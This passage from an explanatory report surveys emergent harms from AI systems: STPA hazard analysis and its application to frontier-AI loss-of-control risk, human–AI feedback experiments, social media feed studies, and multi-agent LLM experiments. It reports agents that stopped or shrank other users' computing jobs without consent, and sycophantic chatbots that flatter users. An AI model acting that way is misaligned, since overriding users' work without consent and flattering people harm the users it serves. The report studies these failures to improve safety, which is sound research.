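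Staff also brought nationality into the process without the model. The committee told the Tweede Kamer that staff in different parts of the tax authority freely exchanged personal data when pursuing "facilitators", the intermediaries they suspected of organising fraud. Staff added names, addresses and sometimes a second nationality to reports of possible fraud. Dobbe's claim that AI systems played a central role in causing the harm fairly describes how some families came under suspicion, but the size of their debts resulted mainly from the law and how officials and judges applied it.

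It is also doubtful that the scandal was a purely emergent harm. One rule cancelled a year's benefit over a missing signature, and anyone who read it could see that it was harsh without studying the rest of the system. When members of parliament asked whether officials had deliberately used nationality to treat people differently, the committee replied that it had not investigated their intentions, so intentional discrimination cannot be ruled out. The case is better evidence that controls can fail at several levels at once than that harm can arise from components that are each safe on their own.

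### Dobbe's lessons for AI

Dobbe draws seven lessons from Leveson's work. The first is that a reliable model is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. He criticises AI safety research for focusing on a model's data, parameters and objectives while neglecting how people use the model. His example is predictive policing, where removing bias from the model's output does not break the feedback loop between patrols and arrest records.

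Dobbe also warns against explaining an accident by its last few events. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance feature, drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway and killed the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla's first statement said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the truck's white side against a bright sky. The NTSB acknowledged errors by both drivers, but also found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and that Autopilot was not designed to identify a crossing truck. Dobbe infers two possible constraints from this. The car could prevent drivers from becoming inattentive, or it could allow Autopilot only where failing to recognise an obstacle would not be dangerous.

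An operator's error usually has causes in the operator's surroundings. Leveson recommends giving operators more than one way to keep a system safe, letting them act in small steps, and making errors visible while they can still be reversed. In the Dutch case, a caseworker could have asked for the missing signature before demanding money, and a manager could have reviewed unusually large demands before the tax authority collected the money.

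Dobbe accepts Leveson's claim that most serious software accidents result from bad requirements rather than coding errors. He thinks large language models make this problem worse because their flexibility makes it hard to specify what they must never do. He also argues that probabilities are a poor substitute for safety constraints, since training a model to make errors less often does not ensure that its remaining errors are harmless.

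Even a well-designed system may become less safe over time. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that organisations under pressure to cut costs tend to drift towards greater risk in a predictable way. Organisations therefore need audits, investigations and reporting systems to detect this drift. Dobbe's last lesson, which he considers the most crucial, is that blame is the enemy of safety, because people will report problems only if they do not expect to be punished.

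A company or government that has caused harm could use this last lesson to avoid blame, especially where so many people were involved that responsibility is already hard to assign. Dobbe replies that critics sometimes misread system safety as shifting responsibility from people to the system, and that it has in fact helped to organise individual accountability. Aviation and healthcare partly support his view. But families who lost their homes may reasonably want to know who was at fault as well as which feedback was missing, and an inquiry can investigate both.

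### Applications to AI in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers apply STPA to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends it as a basis for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The paper argues that developers who look for hazards unsystematically cannot be confident they have found all the important ones. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to situations in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. It warns that each system might operate exactly as trained and still contribute to such a situation.

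*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes one hazard, in which a deployed model becomes more capable or autonomous than its safeguards allow for. The first constraint is that the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. The second is that if they fall behind, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover. These constraints are more useful than a general demand for a safe model because they identify a comparison that somebody has to keep making. But that comparison requires a reliable measure of the model's capabilities, which the constraints do not provide.

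An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University recommends that AI governance start from harms. It criticises the common practice among developers and regulators of starting from a dangerous capability in a model and asking how it could lead to harm. It gives the example of chatbot users who reported harm to their mental or physical health. Developers had installed filters against forbidden content, but long conversations can make a model's safety training less effective. An analyst who started from the harm to these users would be more likely to look at how people use chatbots.

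Evidence that STPA works better than other methods comes largely from its supporters. Leveson writes that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. The handbook gives no figures for these comparisons and refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a large benefit for the time spent, but it is an estimate of what would have happened, and it concerns the reliability of Google's services rather than harm to society.

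A hazard analysis is hard to score because nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare it with, and a longer list may just contain more trivial entries. Analysts can rank scenarios by how bad the loss would be, but STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so they need other evidence, such as incident counts, to decide which to deal with first.

The work also grows quickly. Suppose each of the six parts in the Dutch table can take three kinds of action. Checking every action for Dobbe's four kinds of error gives 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 entries, and each unsafe one needs its own scenarios. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models for some of the repetitive work. This could help analysts be consistent, but someone would still have to judge whether the scenarios were realistic.

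### Boundaries and controllers

Every STPA depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. For a nuclear plant, that means including the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a city.

In a social system, the same advice can produce very different results depending on who does the analysis. A contractor who supplied the Dutch risk-scoring model could have drawn the boundary around the model, found the nationality indicator and stopped there. An analyst at the tax authority might have treated the repayment rule as part of the environment, since only parliament could change the law. Parliament could have included both, but then it would have had to examine its own decisions. Dobbe acknowledges that any model of a system reflects and reinforces relations of power, and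 wants the people at risk to help make it. Their involvement would probably have helped in the Dutch case, because parents knew the effects of full repayment long before the courts responded.

An analysis also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Dobbe thinks the hazards in the childcare case would have been obvious if the analysis had considered the human consequences, and he may be right. But in the case of the 100% fines, UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, warned the government before they took effect that it had no criteria for judging how far a person was to blame. According to the committee, nothing came of the warning, and UWV went on to apply the law strictly.

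STPA also assumes that somebody can impose the missing controls. This is reasonable for an aircraft or a government benefit, where one organisation has authority over most of the parts. It is less reasonable for the pricing programs in the previous section, because the high prices depended on the particular combination of two firms' programs, and neither firm can normally inspect or change its rival's program. An analyst could add to the diagram a regulator with the power to inspect both programs, but a real regulator would need a law granting that power and staff who could use it.

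Leveson distinguishes the systems theory behind her method from complexity theory, which studies how nature and societies adapt. She considers systems theory sufficient for engineering, including the design of organisations. But nobody designs a whole market, and its members may find ways around a new control, as Paz expects firms to do. Countries have no common authority, so there may be nobody to impose a control on them.

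## Experiments with people who use AI systems

Randomised experiments can measure how much people and an AI system make each other's mistakes worse, whereas a hazard analysis can only list ways this might happen. Researchers randomly assign people to use a system or go without it, so any later difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the system. Most such experiments assign and compare individuals, which works well for studying how a system affects its user but poorly for studying effects that spread from one user to another.

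### A bias that passes from people to a model and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether a small human error grows when a model is trained on it. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of twelve faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

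The model amplified the bias because the answers it was trained on were unreliable. People were right only 63% of the time, and a model trained to match such answers does better if it favours the more common one when it is uncertain about the faces. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the model on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". The pictures were no help in predicting these answers, so the best strategy was to answer "more sad" every time, and the model did so. When they trained it on correct answers with the same small bias added, it reproduced the bias without amplifying it.

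Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets, seeing the model's answer to each one after giving their own. Before this stage, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During it, they chose "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first of six blocks and 61.4% in the last. They gave each answer before seeing the model's answer to the same set, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers. In a parallel chain with people in place of the model, the last group's judgements did not change significantly.

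Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the model, but in only 11% of disagreements with another person. Part of this difference came from the label "AI". When Glickman and Sharot presented other people's answers as an AI's, participants changed their answer in 32% of disagreements.

The abstract describes a "snowball effect", but the experiment went through the loop only once, because nobody trained a new model on the last group's answers. The average bias was about 3 percentage points in the first group and 6 in the last. In the earlier loan example, the bank's forecasts also rose quickly at first and then settled at 20 defaults. Researchers would need to run a second and third cycle to tell whether this bias would settle too.

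In one experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 percentage points shifted their estimates by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a follow-up with longer exposure. An accurate algorithm instead cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

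Glickman and Sharot also tested a widely used image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed white men. In an experiment with 100 participants, people who saw these images picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% beforehand. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. Follow-up experiments by the same team gave similar results, but how long the effect lasts is unknown.

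*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic chatbots, which tend to agree with and flatter their users, can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Users nevertheless trusted and preferred these chatbots. If developers train the next model on users' preferences, it could become more sycophantic without anyone wanting it to. However, the finding covers only the chatbots' effect on users, not the effect of users' preferences on later models.

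### Better stories that resemble one another

A tool can also help each user while making the users' combined output worse. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help.

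Stories by writers who were offered one idea from an AI system scored 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. The usefulness score included how publishable the story seemed. When writers were offered up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. Writers who did worst on a separate creativity test gained the most, while those who did best gained almost nothing.

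Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They scored, out of 100, how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. The score rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. Both increases are small on the full scale, but each is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among people working alone.

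Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all of them make it. The two firms that shared a hiring algorithm in an earlier section were in that position. The experiment found a private gain and a loss of variety, which supports only part of the comparison. Each evaluator read six stories, and no writer's rating depended on how many similar stories existed, so it is still a prediction that readers or writers would end up worse off in a market full of such stories.

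The design may also have exaggerated the loss of variety. Everyone writing about the sea received ideas from the same fixed prompt, and nobody could ask the model for more unusual ones. The group with up to five ideas had larger gains in quality without a larger increase in similarity, so better stories need not be more alike. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* (2026) reviews later research and still finds that AI assistance may leave collective diversity unchanged or reduce it. The effect will depend largely on how people use current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4.

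### Feeds during the 2020 election

Social media ranking is the most studied case, because many people suspect that it increases political hostility without anyone intending it to. The suspected mechanism is that platforms promote whatever users react to, and users react to posts that confirm their views or make them angry. During the 2020 US election, academics and staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a series of experiments on consenting users to test parts of this explanation.

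In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced participants' usual feed with a chronological one for three months. Participants spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Participants' political attitudes did not detectably change.

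Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea of the echo chamber. Among 23,377 Facebook users, they reduced the share of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54% to 36% for three months. They found no measurable change in the eight measures of attitudes they had chosen in advance, including affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters). The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A third experiment, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, removed political adverts for six weeks from the feeds of some of its 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users. It found no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

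These results are strong evidence against the claim that a few months of a person's feed strongly affects their politics. The samples were large, the changes to the feeds were substantial, and the researchers could say how large an effect they would have missed. Users in the simulated social network described earlier sorted themselves by party even with a chronological feed, which supports the same conclusion.

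In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) question what the chronological feed was compared with. Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud, and they show that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group, which was using the algorithm. A reader could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation. The criticism is about what people saw, but it also limits the result on attitudes, because the control group saw less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment.

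The dispute extends to Meta's role. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that Meta was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods. But Nyhan and colleagues explain that the academics had the final say over the analysis, received no payment from the company and could publish whatever they found. The criticism gives no reason to think that anyone hid an effect on attitudes.

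### Newer experiments on X and Bluesky

Turning an algorithm off may not undo the effects of turning it on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both changes in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, without the platform's help. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers paid 4,965 of them to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks.

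Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Among the 3,759 people who had started with the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

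Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and that some of them then followed those activists and kept seeing their posts after the algorithm was turned off. This would help explain the null results from 2020, when nearly everyone had already used the algorithm for years. But people who chose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and the results concern one platform at one time.

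In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed how much people saw of one kind of post, rather than the whole method of ranking. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 users of X and gave them a browser extension that rearranged the feed as it loaded. The extension used a language model to identify posts that showed at least four of eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. It left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week moving such posts down for some people and adding more of them for others.

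People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Piccardi and colleagues found that those who saw fewer hostile posts finished 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more finished 2.5 points colder. The true size of the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points, and the second is about as uncertain. Seeing more hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but these feelings had faded by the final survey. The researchers equate the shifts in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. They did not test whether the shifts lasted beyond the day after the experiment.

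This conflicts less with the 2020 results than it seems. If ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, a shift of 2.1 points would be about 0.11 standard deviations, just below the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. Piccardi and colleagues also removed about 91% of the hostile posts in one group, a more precise change than showing less content from like-minded sources. Their result shows that hostile posts can polarise people, but not that X's ranking does so overall, and Gauthier and colleagues found no such overall effect.

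William Brady and colleagues used Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds, to test what ranking by engagement promotes. They assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content compared with a chronological feed and one designed to diversify extreme content. It also made people worse at judging what other users consider normal. This could affect other users too if people who overestimate how angry everyone is then write angrier posts themselves.

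### When one person's feed affects another's

In some experiments, one participant's treatment affects another participant's outcome, which statisticians call interference. If this happens, an experiment that compares individuals can miss most of the harm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone on a platform has an engagement-based feed. A user's hostility on a scale from 0 to 100 is

40 + 2 if the user's own feed is engagement-based + 20 × the share of all users who have such a feed.

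The last term is there because people with engagement-based feeds write angrier posts, which everyone reads. At present, each user's hostility is 40 + 2 + 20 = 62. Researchers now move a random 1% of users to a chronological feed:

| | Hostility |
|---|---|
| The 1% with a chronological feed | 40 + 0 + 19.8 = 59.8 |
| The other 99% | 40 + 2 + 19.8 = 61.8 |
| Everyone, if the whole platform switched | 40 + 0 + 0 = 40 |

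The experiment finds a difference of 2 points, which correctly measures the effect of changing one person's feed. Switching the whole platform would reduce hostility by 22 points. If posts did not affect other users, the last term would be zero and the experiment would still find a difference of 2 points. The result therefore cannot be used to distinguish a platform with a large network effect from one with none.

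Interference can also make an effect look too large. If two writers share 100 readers equally and an algorithm promotes one of them, the split may become 60 to 40. Comparing the two would put the effect of promotion at 20 readers, but promoting both would leave each with 50.

The Facebook experiments faced the first problem. Nyhan and colleagues' whole sample was about one in 10,000 of the 231 million American adults who used Facebook each month, so the participants still read posts by people whose feeds had not changed. Their null result is weak evidence about what would happen if everyone's feed changed together. But it is also no evidence that effects spread between users, and anyone who blames ranking for polarising a whole country still has to show that they do.

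### Randomising whole groups

Researchers can reduce interference by assigning treatments to whole groups of people who mostly interact with one another, such as towns or online communities. Suppose that users in the example get 90% of their posts from their own group and the rest from the platform at large, and that half of the groups switch to chronological feeds. In those groups, 5% of the posts users see come from people with engagement-based feeds, so hostility is 40 + 0 + 1 = 41. In the other groups, the share is 95%, so hostility is 40 + 2 + 19 = 61. Researchers would now measure 20 of the 22 points.

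The price is precision. People in one group tend to resemble each other and to react to the same local events, so a thousand people in one town provide much less information than a thousand strangers. For groups of equal size *m*, statisticians divide the number of participants by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. With 200 groups of 100 people and a ρ of 5%, the divisor is 5.95, so 20,000 participants are worth about 3,400 whom the researchers had assigned individually. At that rate, an experiment in groups would need about 7,500 participants to be as precise as one the size of Piccardi and colleagues', which had 1,256.

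Real networks also seldom divide neatly into separate groups, and outsiders can rarely change the feeds of a whole community. Piccardi and colleagues' extension works on one consenting person's browser at a time. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics notes in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) that experiments on a platform's features generally need the platform's cooperation, which it rarely gives. Randomising groups needs more cooperation, since the platform has to change the feeds of people who never signed up for a study.

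A platform could most easily run such an experiment when it is already introducing a new algorithm. It could start in randomly chosen regions and measure what people there post as well as what they see. If a large enough experiment of this kind found no effect, it would provide evidence against a network-wide effect, which the 2020 experiments could not do.

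## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can run a community of AI agents many times from the same starting point and change a single sentence between runs, whereas they can rarely change the feeds of a whole community of people. If only the information passing among the agents changes, a difference in results too large for chance must come from that change. These communities are artificial, however, and often consist of copies of one model playing a simple game.

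### One warning on two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 agents a daily choice between two identical roads. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model. If n of N agents take a road, the trip takes

20 + 80n/N minutes.

With 25 agents on each road, everyone travels for 60 minutes. If a share p of the agents takes one road, the average trip across both roads takes

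60 + 160(p − ½)<sup>2</sup> minutes,

so any imbalance costs time, up to an average of 100 minutes when everyone takes the same road.

Each agent knew the rules and its own road and travel time on the previous five days. Ezaki and colleagues varied only a daily message to all agents. They ran each version ten times for 60 rounds, with these median results:

| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) |
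|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |

Without a message, almost every agent changed roads every day, so the jam moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% of agents used the same road day after day. They avoided the nearly empty road, usually explaining that other drivers would switch to it or crowd it, so the predicted rush never came. The forecast was wrong every day, but each new message repeated it. When Ezaki and colleagues extended the ten runs to 100 rounds, the pattern persisted in every group.

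Suppose that 47 agents are on one road and three are on the other. Each of the 47 travels for 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If one of them switched, the other road would carry four agents and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving that agent about 69 minutes. Agents hardly ever made this switch, which suggests a weakness in each agent as well as in the group. A tester could have found it by putting a single agent among scripted drivers and watching it stay on the slow road despite five days of bad experience. But a tester who read only one day's answer would have seen a plausible reason for avoiding the other road, namely that other drivers were about to crowd it.

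The same warning helped when only some agents received it and the rest saw yesterday's travel times. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. About 70% of agents that see travel times choose the road that was emptier yesterday, which is too many, while only about 4% of warned agents do. If a share w receives the warning, the roads should balance when

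0.70(1 − w) + 0.04w = 0.50,

which gives a w of about 0.30. The best results came with slightly fewer, five agents out of 20 and 12 out of 50. Nobody had improved the agents themselves. The group did better because its members no longer all reacted in the same way.

The effect was much weaker in two other companies' models. The warning added about 3 minutes with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, warned groups averaged 70 to 75 minutes instead of 92. But more reasoning did not help GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model. At its default reasoning setting, it crowded one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone. Ezaki and colleagues also told all agents to consider how others might react to the same information, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

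### Groups that include people

Ezaki and colleagues paid 240 people to play the same game in groups of 20. Half of the groups saw the previous day's travel times and half received the tip with the warning. Travel times averaged about 62 minutes in both conditions, roughly what they would have been if each person had chosen by coin toss.

In the warned groups, some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and these habits lasted through the game. Only 11 of 120 people followed it in fewer than a tenth of the rounds, compared with 98 of 100 agents. These differences among people may have kept the roads balanced, though the experiment did not isolate them as the cause. The human and all-agent groups also played at different times and with different incentives.

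Another 240 people played in mixed groups, in which everyone received the tip and the warning:

| Group | Whole group (minutes) | People (minutes) | Agents (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 62 | 57 | 67 |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 71 | 44 | 80 |

People gradually learned to take the road that the agents avoided, even though they didn't know how many agents there were. Their average guess was 63%, when the true share was 25%. With 15 agents on one road and five people on the other, the formula gives 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people, or 70 on average. The people therefore came close to the best result that the agents' behaviour allowed.

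A traffic authority that looked only at the group average might conclude that adding people had mostly solved the problem, although the agents' trips took almost twice as long as the people's. The agents' delays affected nobody in the game, but if the agents had been making the choice for customers, those customers would have had the longer trips.

### Two servers and a correct report

The agents on the crowded road ignored evidence against their choice, but *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a case in which agents used correct evidence and the group still wasted capacity. Each of 16 agents had one job to finish on either of two servers before a deadline. The larger server had failed and then recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable.

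Agents first had to discover that the server could recover. In one version with GPT-6 Luna, they missed 61% of deadlines. When the researchers added 69 words explaining that the server might recover, the agents missed 7%. A reminder of similar length about the existing rules reduced the rate only to 52%.

Ezaki and colleagues studied what happens after a discovery by scripting the earlier rounds, leaving nine agents with one decision each. The larger server could process six jobs and the smaller one two, so the group could finish at most eight of its nine jobs. All nine agents saw a record showing that a job had just succeeded on the larger server. In four of the five models tested, nearly every agent then chose that server, so the group finished six jobs and left the smaller server idle. In the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, too many agents chose the smaller server, and groups finished 4.9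 jobs on average.

No agent could see the others' choices. If each had independently picked the larger server with about 74% probability, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average. Telling agents how many competitors they had did not reliably make them spread out between the servers.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Groups finished this many jobs on average:

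| Model | No number | One number for the whole group | A different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The last two columns come from the same prompts, which the researchers sorted into groups in two ways. With Sol, 160 of 216 answers chose the larger server when group members shared a number, and 158 did when their numbers differed. A tester who graded these answers one at a time would have found almost no difference, but one arrangement led to two more finished jobs per group than the other. This is strong evidence that a loss can depend on how agents are combined and not show up in tests of each agent alone.

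The simulated loss was only one or two jobs, and it disappeared when six jobs remained instead of nine or when agents had a second chance to choose. Random numbers also helped Haiku and Luna little. Haiku spread its requests only when an explicit rule sent agents with low numbers to the smaller server. Haiku groups finished 7.3 jobs on average when the other agents could choose freely, and Haiku and Sol groups finished about 7.5 when the rule also sent the other agents to the larger server.

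### Bias that appears only in a group

Agents can also influence one another directly. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered their last five rounds and did not know that they belonged to a group. With all four models the researchers tested, the whole group eventually settled on one letter.

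Every letter was worth the same, so each should have won equally often, but some won much more often. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents with no memory of earlier rounds showed no significant preference. Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, so any initial bias was probably under two percentage points. But by an agent's third round, the chance of choosing M had risen to 56%.

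The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. Agents that failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. This gave M a small advantage, which grew because agents increasingly met partners who already used it.

These agents were individually unbiased only before they had any memory. Their later reactions were lopsided, which a sufficiently thorough test of one agent could have revealed. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measuring how a model responds to every possible memory in a two-word game. They used the results to simulate groups, which behaved much like groups of real agents. But they could tell which word would win only by running the simulation.

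Group size also mattered. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size they settled on the same word every time. That threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a result from a small test group may not hold for a larger one.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training text and reproduced the known result. They also thought that agreement was trivial, because agents repeat whatever has just worked. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that repeating a successful letter can hinder wider agreement, since different pairs start with different letters. When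 they asked several models about the game, all the models assumed a single opponent. The reply is most convincing about the bias, because a model could have learned from its training text that such games end in agreement, but probably not that the group should settle on M rather than Q.

A group of agents settling on a letter harms nobody. A shared habit in how agents sort job applicants or describe patients would matter more, but these experiments did not test whether such habits develop.

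### Separate agents or one coordinator

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used tasks closer to office work. It compared a single agent serving several users with a team of agents, one for each user. In the main task, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The researchers' requests implied which jobs were important, but nobody gave the agents a common ranking or goal.

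With Claude Opus 5, the single coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team whose members could message each other achieved 30%, and a team that could not communicate achieved 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Many agents in the larger teams never did anything. As teams grew from four members to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Those that did act often used the budget on work they could not finish. Some GPT agents and agents running on Qwen, a Chinese model, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a group can score well even when its agents do things that individual users would object to.

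Separate agents also did worse in three other settings. For each setting, Paliskara and colleagues found at least one change that closed much of the gap. These are the results for Opus 5:

| Task | Coordinator | Team | Change that helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a computing budget | 64% of best value | 30% | A lead that ranked jobs by value put teams of four and eight above the coordinator |
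| Merge software fixes before a release | 92% of best value | 81% | A lead, a shared priority order and an instruction to drop the last fix raised the score to 97% |
| Fit urgent patients into a full clinic calendar | 84% success | 71% | Instructions to book the same day and act on relatives' information raised success to 95% |
| Place a group order or booking | Met a user's special request about twice as often as teams | | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of failed runs, against 46% when rerun unchanged |

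In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that paid, but the software often delivered it after that agent had already paid. This is an ordinary design fault that a platform can fix. Appointing a lead to handle checkout made almost no difference, although a similar remedy had worked for the computing budget.

The coordinator has an advantage in this comparison because it receives every user's request. But missing information cannot explain the whole gap. In the clinic scenarios where facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent knew all the relevant facts in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed. More communication did not always help. Opus 5 teams with a messaging tool successfully booked 70% of patients, compared with 81% for teams that shared only the calendar and patient notes.

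### Diffusion of responsibility

The idle agents with a shared budget resemble people who see an emergency and wait for someone else to help. Psychologists call this tendency to leave a problem to others in a group "diffusion of responsibility". In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether it makes teams of AI agents less safe, even when all the agents work for the same user.

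In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, while a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both. There were 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even without a false alarm, the average cost would be

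(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to decide how many deaths to risk in order to save money. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided up the work, and the coders could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

The gap between teams and single agents was largest with the most capable model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's programs, which means they missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points,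 and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore could not infer from one task how safe its team of agents would be on another.

To explain the sepsis gap, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix this. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting statistically for testing reduced this difference to 18.4 points. Also adjusting for noticing the harm reduced the difference to 16.8 points, and adding attempts to fix the harm reduced it to 3.9.

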